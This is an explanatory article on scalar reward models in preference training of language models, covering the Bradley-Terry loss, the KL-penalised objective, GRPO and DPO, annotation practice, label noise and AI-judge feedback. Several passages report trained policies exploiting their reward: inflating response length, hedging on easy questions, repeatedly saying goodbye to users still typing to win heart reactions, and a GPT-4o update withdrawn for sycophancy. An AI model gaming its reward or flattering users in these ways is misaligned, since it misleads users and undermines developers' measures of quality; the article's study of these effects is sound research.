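# Scalar reward models in industrial preference training of language models

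## What a scalar reward model is and how it is used in training

A scalar reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. AI companies train such networks on judgments from people or language models, then use the number in place of a judge while they train a language model. This happens late in training, after the language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, which makes it fluent but does not make it follow instructions.

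Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule for producing responses to prompts. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

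### Why training needs a learned score

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can supply. When OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts in 2020, the reinforcement learning ran for a million episodes, each consisting of one summary and one score, according to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) released the project's 64,832 human comparisons. A network trained on the comparisons can score all other summaries using only the compute needed to run it.

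Many tasks also have no answer that a program could check. A program can verify a sum, for example, but not the quality of a summary. Researchers had long relied on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from models optimised for the learned score to those from models optimised for ROUGE. Customers' requests are also mostly open-ended. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort prompts from users of OpenAI's programming interface (API). Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and classification and question answering about 18%.

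### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Researchers trained policies with learned reward models on games and simulated robots before companies applied the method to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a system that had no access to the game score or any hand-written reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip, taking three to five seconds a pair. A network learned a reward from these choices while a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to increase that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which people recognise at once but would struggle to define in a formula. The team asked for comparisons instead of grades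 because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text. Labellers picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and a reward model was trained to predict their choices. The summariser was then trained by reinforcement learning to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. The resulting model had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and people preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, since the labellers liked longer summaries and the models learned to write them. For a 6.7-billion-parameter version, controlling for length lowered the preference rate from about 70% to 65%.

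InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI from the language model GPT-3, extended the procedure from one task to whatever customers typed. It has three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model training.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses apiece. A ranking breaks down into *preference pairs*: two responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which one the judge found better. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. A network of 6 billion parameters learned to predict the labels.
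3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy responded to prompts from a third set of about 31,000, which carried no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

Labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Many of these labellers had also supplied the training data, which could have biased the result in InstructGPT's favour, but a separate group who had not labelled any training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the InstructGPT models had become the default on its API by January 2022.

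In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) still present the three stages as the standard process, though PPO now has several alternatives in the last stage. They give two reasons for not stopping after supervised fine-tuning. Demonstrations usually cost more to collect than preferences, and reinforcement learning lets the policy find responses better than any in the demonstrations.

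### The Bradley–Terry probability and the loss

A preference pair records which response won, while the network has to output a number for each response separately. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Reward models use scores that can be negative, so one writes $p_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

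$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

The logistic curve is an assumption about how judges err. Zeng and colleagues derive it by supposing that a judge perceives each response's true value plus random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and drawn from the standard Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the formula above. Real judges may not behave this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to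 a complicated feedback process, not as a claim that human values are literally a single number.

Training follows from the formula by maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the winning response, $y_l$ for the losing one, and $r_\phi$ for the network with parameters $\phi$. The model gives each label the probability $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset $D$ is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise:

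$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in $D$. Training with this loss is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the score difference as its input. The network is usually a language model whose word-predicting output layer has been replaced by a small layer that produces one number. Later pipelines change both the network and the loss.

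Suppose the reward model scores the winning response 1.2 and the losing one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted chance of a win is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$, and the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If the labeller had picked the other response, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Larger errors produce larger corrections, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model gave to the label. That magnitude is 0.269 when the label agrees with the scores and 0.731 when it contradicts them.

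Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.2. The difference is still 1.0, so the win probability is still 0.731 and the loss is still 0.313.

### Scores without a zero point

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so training does not determine the zero point, and developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' demonstrations.

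Even after a single shift of that kind, the scores for each prompt can still be shifted by a different amount. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so one could add 5 to the score of every response to a request for a poem and subtract 3 from the score of every response to a tax question without changing the loss on any pair. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general result that two reward functions that differ only by some function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, imply the same preference probabilities and lead to the same best policy under the training objective in the next part of this section. A score of 3.0 for a poem and 1.0 for a tax answer therefore does not show that the poem is better.

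Comparing reward scores across prompts requires a further assumption or different data. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the value of some reference response makes the best-fitting reward unique. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would link those prompts' scores. In practice, one network scores all prompts, so its scores may be roughly comparable across them, but the usual loss does not measure whether they are.

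The gap between two scores has a meaning under the model, although the position of zero does not. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. A single score is not a probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns in particular against treating it as the chance that a response is correct. A system that needs probabilities, for instance to decide when to block an unsafe answer, has to add a separate calibration step to convert the scores.

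### The training objective

Once the reward model exists, developers hold it fixed and train the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own responses $y$ to prompts $x$ from the training set. The right-hand term is the *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the policy as it was after supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient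 $\beta$ scales the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to give some response, the logarithm is 2.3, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers that response's score by 0.23.

The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Take the two responses from the earlier example, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and suppose the reference model gives each of them half the time and never gives any other. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the better-scored response 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives it more than 99.99% of the time. A small $\beta$ thus turns a modest difference in score into near certainty, whether or not the reward model had the difference right.

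Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. OpenAI describes the reward model as "only a proxy for human preferences", and in the summarisation project, pushing its score higher eventually made the summaries worse. For the main InstructGPT models, the objective also rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pre-training text. OpenAI added this term because reinforcement learning had lowered performance on some standard language tests.

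PPO, the algorithm in the early pipelines, compares each response's reward with the expected reward, which it estimates using an additional network called a value function. This network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value function. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of responses, 64 in DeepSeek's experiments. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

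If four responses score 1.2, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, their average is 0.5 and their adjusted values are about 1.41, 0.40, −0.61 and −1.21. Adding 5 to all four scores would not change these values, so GRPO never depends on comparing scores between prompts. However, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a group whose scores differ only in the second decimal place produces adjusted values as large as a group whose scores differ widely, even though the small differences may be noise in the reward model.

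### Other uses of the score

The score is also useful without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-N sampling*, the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) got their best results in *WebGPT* this way. They trained GPT-3 to imitate people who answered questions by searching the web, then used a reward model to choose among its answers. People preferred the chosen answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. This method requires generating N responses for every one delivered.

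Nakano and colleagues call this rejection sampling. The name now often refers to a training method in which developers sample several responses per prompt, keep the good ones and fine-tune the policy on them as if they were demonstrations. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for mathematics that keeps the responses with correct answers. When there is no correct answer to check, developers can select responses by their reward scores.

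Developers can also filter training data by dropping examples with low scores. The missing zero point matters most here, because a single cut-off for a whole dataset treats scores on different prompts as comparable. It may discard every example of one kind of request merely because the reward model happens to give lower scores on those prompts. Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt avoids this problem. Ouyang and colleagues also used the score to choose between versions of their supervised model, which avoids the problem too, because every version responds to the same prompts and the prompt-specific shifts cancel.

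### Verifiers, generative reward models and DPO

A *verifier* is a program or other check of whether an answer is right, such as a unit test for code. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses no preference data in its GRPO set-up, where the reward is 1 if the response matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score or ranking, whereas a scalar reward model produces its score directly. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines the two.

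*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the reward becomes $\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the awkward term $Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of a learned score. Let $\rho_w$ be the policy's probability of giving the winning response divided by the reference model's probability of giving it, and let $\rho_l$ be the same ratio for the losing response. The loss on one preference pair is then

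$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_w - \beta\log\rho_l\big),$$

which falls as $\rho_w$ grows relative to $\rho_l$.

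## How companies collect human judgments

The labels in a preference dataset come from people who read model responses and record a judgment, usually as paid work under written instructions. The format of that judgment limits what a reward model can learn from it.

### What annotators are asked to do

In the simplest format, a person chooses between two responses. The choice shows which response the reward model should score higher, but not how much better that response is or whether either one is any good.

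InstructGPT's contractors first viewed several responses to a prompt one at a time. They gave each an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses, with ties allowed. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings and dropped the ties.

Ranking saves labour because nine responses yield 36 preference pairs, but the pairs are not independent. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already places A above C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 separate choices could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, memorising its training examples and predicting new ones worse. This happened because each of the nine responses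 appeared in eight pairs and could drive eight separate updates. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting, and the network had to evaluate each response only once.

A third format records the strength of the preference. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes annotators who compared two responses and marked the preferred one as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, strength corresponds to the gap between the two responses' scores. If "negligibly better" meant a 55% chance of winning, the gap would be 0.2, and if "significantly better" meant 95%, it would be 2.9. Annotators don't give probabilities, so developers have to choose how to convert the labels, which Apple does in its loss function.

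The same labels can also mean different things to different groups of annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Annotators chose the better of two responses and rated the strength of their preference on three levels. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses. Annotators from one contracting firm, Scale AI, mostly gave clear verdicts of "better", while those from another, Translated, gave many more verdicts close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the firms may have trained their workers differently, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier, which would have made the responses closer in quality.

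Ratings on separate attributes help explain why a response won. Apple's annotators graded each response for instruction following, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Unlike comparisons, grades place each response on a fixed scale, so they can link responses to different prompts as long as annotators apply the scale consistently. Apple added the grades as an extra term in training its reward model and found that this made the model more accurate. NVIDIA's guidelines have five ratings: correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They also fix the order in which these count towards the preference, with helpfulness first.

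Annotators can also edit a response. Apple (2025) used this format for tasks in which the model calls other software. An annotator makes a request, inspects the model's sequence of calls, corrects a mistake and lets the model continue from there. An edit shows where the error was, which a choice between two finished attempts does not. It also implies a preference pair, because the corrected step should be better than the original. Apple, however, collected the corrected sequences as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. For its reward model, the company kept the 2024 combination of preference labels and separate grades, and added comparisons of responses to prompts that contain images.

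### Who the annotators are and what they are told

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and kept the team small so that researchers could work closely with it. It screened candidates by measuring how often they agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses, and by grading the responses they wrote to delicate prompts. The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written responses. OpenAI also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35. Filipino and Bangladeshi were the most common nationalities, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. More than 96% of the data was in English.

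More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 pairs of responses for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. NVIDIA required annotators to have a relevant degree for science and mathematics prompts, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for non-English prompts. The dataset covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages besides English, and Chinese makes up 30% of the non-English part. Annotators could use a search engine to check facts but could not use language models.

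Instructions also determine what a label means. While collecting training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because it cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. The InstructGPT reward model was therefore trained on labels based on different priorities from those OpenAI used to evaluate the finished policy.

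The instructions a company gives its annotators may affect how well a reward model recognizes correct answers. NVIDIA told its code annotators to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it was correct. A reward model trained only on these comparisons picked the better response in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, where the better response is the correct one and guessing would score 50%. A model trained only on the company's science and mathematics comparisons scored 66.7% on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues think the emphasis on comments and style is a likely reason for the lower score, but they did not test this by collecting labels under different instructions.

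### Who writes the responses

Reward models are most reliable on responses like those in their training data, so it matters which models wrote the responses that annotators compared. For InstructGPT, most responses came from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and some came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI noted that developers can keep up with a changing policy by repeatedly collecting new comparisons on the latest policy, training a new reward model, and then training a new policy.

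Apple's 2024 process alternated between collecting labels and training models. For each batch of labels, Apple assembled a "model committee" from its latest promising models and the best ones from earlier rounds. The latest models were trained with supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, DPO, a variant of DPO, or reinforcement learning. Annotators compared the committee's responses. Apple then updated the reward model with the new labels, trained another set of models with each method, and formed a new committee from them. The company calls using a diverse set of strong models one of the most important lessons from its work on RLHF.

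Variety among the models that write the responses matters because a comparison can only penalise a flaw that one response has and the other lacks. If a single model writes both and invents a source in each, the reward model cannot learn from that pair that invented sources are bad. Models trained by different methods tend to have different faults. Apple found that methods which learn from bad examples as well as good ones, such as DPO and reinforcement learning, improved mathematics and other reasoning more, while rejection sampling improved instruction following and writing more. Recent, strong models also produce pairs in which both responses are good. The reward model needs such pairs in its training data because, late in the language model's training, it mostly has to separate good responses from slightly better ones.

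Apple also used the committee for rejection sampling, using the newest reward model to choose among all the members' responses to each prompt. It trained its small on-device model on more than a million responses chosen this way.

An open dataset cannot track one company's policy model, because its users will train many different models. For its open dataset, NVIDIA collected responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and each pair of responses came from two different models. This gives wide coverage, but the responses reflect the models of that date.

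### Agreement and the accuracy ceiling

InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed on 77.3%, so screening does not seem to have produced the agreement. Researchers who judged summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another 73% of the time. Apple found in 2025 that its graders differed on 20–30% of the preference data, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. This disagreement comes partly from carelessness or error and partly from people wanting different things.

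HelpSteer3-Preference has a reliability of 0.890 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The figure is not comparable with the percentages above, partly because NVIDIA removed much of the disagreement before calculating it. Between three and five people judged each pair, and NVIDIA kept the three judgments closest to one another. If four annotators gave 2, 2, 1 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second response, NVIDIA would drop the −3 and round the average of the other three from 1.67 to 2. It discarded any pair whose three closest judgments were more than two points apart.

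Errors in the labels limit how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose the labels name the better response 75% of the time. A perfect reward model always prefers the better response, so it matches the labels 75% of the time, and its measured accuracy is 75%. More generally, if the model picks the better response with probability $a$, the label does so with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, then

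$$\text{measured accuracy} = aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

The first term covers cases where the model and the label are both right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. With $q = 0.75$, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and a perfect model scores 75%, so a real difference of ten points shrinks to five. Noisy test labels therefore make reward models look more alike than they are. A model that scored well above 75% on these labels would have to be predicting the annotators' mistakes.

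Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. At $q = 0.75$, they agree only 62.5% of the time. InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% corresponds to $q \approx 0.84$ if every pair was equally hard, and a perfect reward model would then score about 84%. The same rate would result if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 55%, but then no model could be expected to score above 72.6%. The highest accuracy a model can be expected to reach lies between these two figures.

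Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of contractors in the group left out with 69.6%. The best possible accuracy for the first task might be only slightly above 72.4%, or it might be 11 points higher. Several judgments of each pair would show which pairs were hard, but OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons because of the cost.

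Repeated labels also reduce the noise. If three annotators are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, at three times the cost. Apple also reduced the problem when choosing prompts for reinforcement learning. It trained a second reward model to predict, among other things, whether annotators' preferences would be consistent with their ratings of overall helpfulness, and favoured prompts with high consistency. Overall satisfaction in human evaluations rose by 1.3–2.0% over the previous set of text prompts. The model was probably trained less on subjective requests as a result, since graders disagreed most on those.

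### Length, formatting and hedging

Independent errors partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a taste that most annotators share remains, and the reward model learns it as though it were quality. Length is the best-documented example. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the preferred responses were longer on average in every category, by 9% for general prompts, 11% for science and mathematics, 19% for code and 4% for languages other than English. They also contained 43% to 76% more bold passages. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, length should usually have no direct effect on the preference, and the shorter response should win a tie.

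These averages do not prove a bias toward length, because a longer response may be more complete. RM-Bench provides a cleaner test because it has short and long versions of both correct and incorrect responses. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on their English data and another on their non-English data, where the preference for length was weakest. When both responses were short, the English-trained model scored the correct one higher 84.6% of the time. When only the incorrect response was long, this fell to 59.8%. For the other model, it fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

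Reinforcement learning then amplified the difference. On one set of test prompts, the starting policy wrote an average of 1,828 characters per response. After training against the English reward model, it wrote 6,920, about four times the average length of the responses that annotators had compared. Training against the non-English reward model left the length almost unchanged, at 1,830. On three benchmarks of response quality, the policy with the longer responses also scored highest among those NVIDIA trained, so some of the extra text may have been useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that beginners may welcome explanations they did not ask for. In one example, however, the policy answered a request for a folk tune in a text-based music notation with the tune, a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips on composing.

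How annotators rate confident wording depends partly on their instructions. OpenAI told its contractors to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. InstructGPT later hedged on easy questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned the contractors' preference for caution. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT responded that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

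### Feedback from product users

Contractors judge responses to prompts that other people wrote, so they have to guess what those people wanted. A popular product has millions of users who rate responses to their own prompts and know what they wanted. These ratings cost little to collect, but users follow no guidelines, and only some choose to give ratings. Apple says it does not train its foundation models on user interactions, while Meta has trained a reward model on them.

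In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love Reaction", that people can attach to a response from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of responses receive one. The team chose it over the thumbs-up because it was more strongly associated with new users still being active in their second week. Love Reactions were over-represented in the training set, appearing on 10% of its million responses. The team used this set to train a network, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to predict whether a response would receive a Love Reaction. Each example is a single response labelled yes or no, with no comparison by an annotator. A "no" usually means that the user did not react, which is weak evidence of a bad response.

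Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love Reactions when users tried each version. Han and colleagues then trained three policies that differed only in the weight on this score, with the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each policy answered at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on the Love score | Change in Love Reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
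|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Even the largest gain was small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million responses to about 1,280. The policies became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The policies also learned to say goodbye, as users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones. Ratings of this kind can also reward flattery. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training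 of a GPT-4o update, then withdrew the update in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

Users often express their opinion in their next message instead of clicking on anything. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on such messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The team had a language model sort the messages into five levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit thanks, and treated a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive. They left out the neutral level, which gave 186,000 responses labelled from 1 to 4.

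The reward model estimates the probabilities that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The response's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected label. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Because all responses are labeled on the same scale, scores for different prompts share a zero point, unlike scores learned from preference pairs.

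The larger of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the RM-Bench pairs in which the worse response has the more impressive style. The best of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, an older test, the larger model scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best conventional model. The comparison left out NVIDIA's much larger non-English reward model, which had scored 80.0% on the same difficult RM-Bench pairs in 2025. User feedback can therefore compete with many annotated datasets, but these results do not show that it beats the best ones.

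Both projects had trouble with refusals, because users tend to dislike them even when they are justified. Meta's reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, and filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score. Peng and colleagues used a language model to look for negative reactions to proper refusals and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. With these corrections, their smaller model preferred the refusal in 90.4% of test pairs involving sensitive requests, up from 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, it preferred the helpful response to a refusal in only 72.0% of pairs, down from 97.0%.

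A large user base also helps because it provides data from more people than a small team of contractors can. Peng and colleagues built training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the reward models trained on data from more users were consistently more accurate.

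## How AI judgments are produced and mixed with human ones

Companies can also ask a language model, called a *judge model*, to compare two responses. Its answers are called *AI feedback*, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback is abbreviated RLAIF. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that a label from GPT-4 cost about $0.06 at 2023 prices, less than a tenth of the price of a human label.

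*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that a judge model does. The value of AI feedback depends on how much the two probabilities differ and how the difference affects the reward model and the policy.

### From a prompt to a soft label

Lee and colleagues, who worked at Google, used this procedure:

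1. The developer writes a prompt with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text and its two candidate responses, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=". The instructions may simply ask which response is better, or they may list criteria like those that human annotators receive.
2. The judge gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The developer reads off the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescales them so that they add up to 1.
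3. The developer swaps the two responses and asks again.
4. The developer averages the two probabilities for the same response. The result is a *soft label*, a target probability between 0 and 1 that this response is better.

Suppose response A comes first, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, with the rest on other tokens. Rescaling these two probabilities to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. After the responses swap places, A is response 2, and the judge gives "2" a probability of 0.57 and "1" a probability of 0.38, so A gets 0.57/0.95 = 0.60. The soft label for A is the average, (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70, and B gets 0.30.

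Swapping the order of the responses matters because judges often favour one position. A judge that gave the first response 0.90 whatever it contained would give A 0.90 when it came first and 0.10 when it came second. These average to 0.50, a tie.

The reward model then learns to match the soft label. If $q$ is the label for A and $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's, the loss on the pair is

$$-q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

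which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$. For $q = 0.70$ the best gap is 0.85. With a plain win for A, $q$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so nothing in that pair tells the reward model that the judge was unsure.

### How well judges agree with people

Google's largest judge, PaLM 2 L, matched human preferences on 76.1% of summary pairs when prompted only to choose the better one. Adding detailed instructions and a request to explain its reasoning before answering raised agreement to 78.0%. Worked examples did not help with summaries, and including eight of them lowered agreement to 69.8%. On Anthropic's public dialogue data, the best prompts produced 69.1% agreement for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

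Lee and colleagues compare the AI judge's 78% agreement with human annotators to the 73–77% agreement among people on the same summarisation dataset. The comparison favours the judge because they tested it only on summary pairs where the annotators had expressed high confidence.

The size of the judge made a larger difference than the prompt. The medium PaLM 2 model agreed with people 73.8% of the time and the smallest 62.7%. Part of the gap came from position bias. The largest model chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, the medium one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always favoured the first response, and the two smaller ones nearly always favoured the second. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also reports a preference for the second position. Agreement with people rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the response people preferred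 moved from first to second. Since the direction of the bias varies between models, a fixed correction would not work for all of them, but averaging over both orders does not require knowing the direction.

Position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Such pairs are common late in training.

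### Replacing human labels altogether

Lee and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of human and AI labels on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, then trained a policy against each. All the policies and reward models started from the smallest PaLM 2 model. People ranked the policies' responses for the first two tasks, and rated each response as harmless or harmful for the third.

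| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model's accuracy on human choices** | | |
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Dialogue, judged for helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Dialogue, judged for harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |
| **Policy's results** | | |
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the supervised model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless responses | 76% | 88% |

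In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to the human-feedback policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% of the time on helpful dialogue. Neither figure differed significantly from an even split. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, and correcting for length lowered their summary win rates against it to 61% for the human-feedback policy and 59% for the AI-feedback policy.

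The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate in every task than those trained on human labels, but their policies did as well or better. One reason may be that the accuracy test favours human labels, since it uses choices from the same annotators who supplied the human training data. For summaries, labels from the simple prompt also produced a more accurate reward model than labels from the detailed prompt (77.9% against 74.2%), but a worse policy. Accuracy on held-out human choices therefore does not reliably predict which labels will train the better policy.

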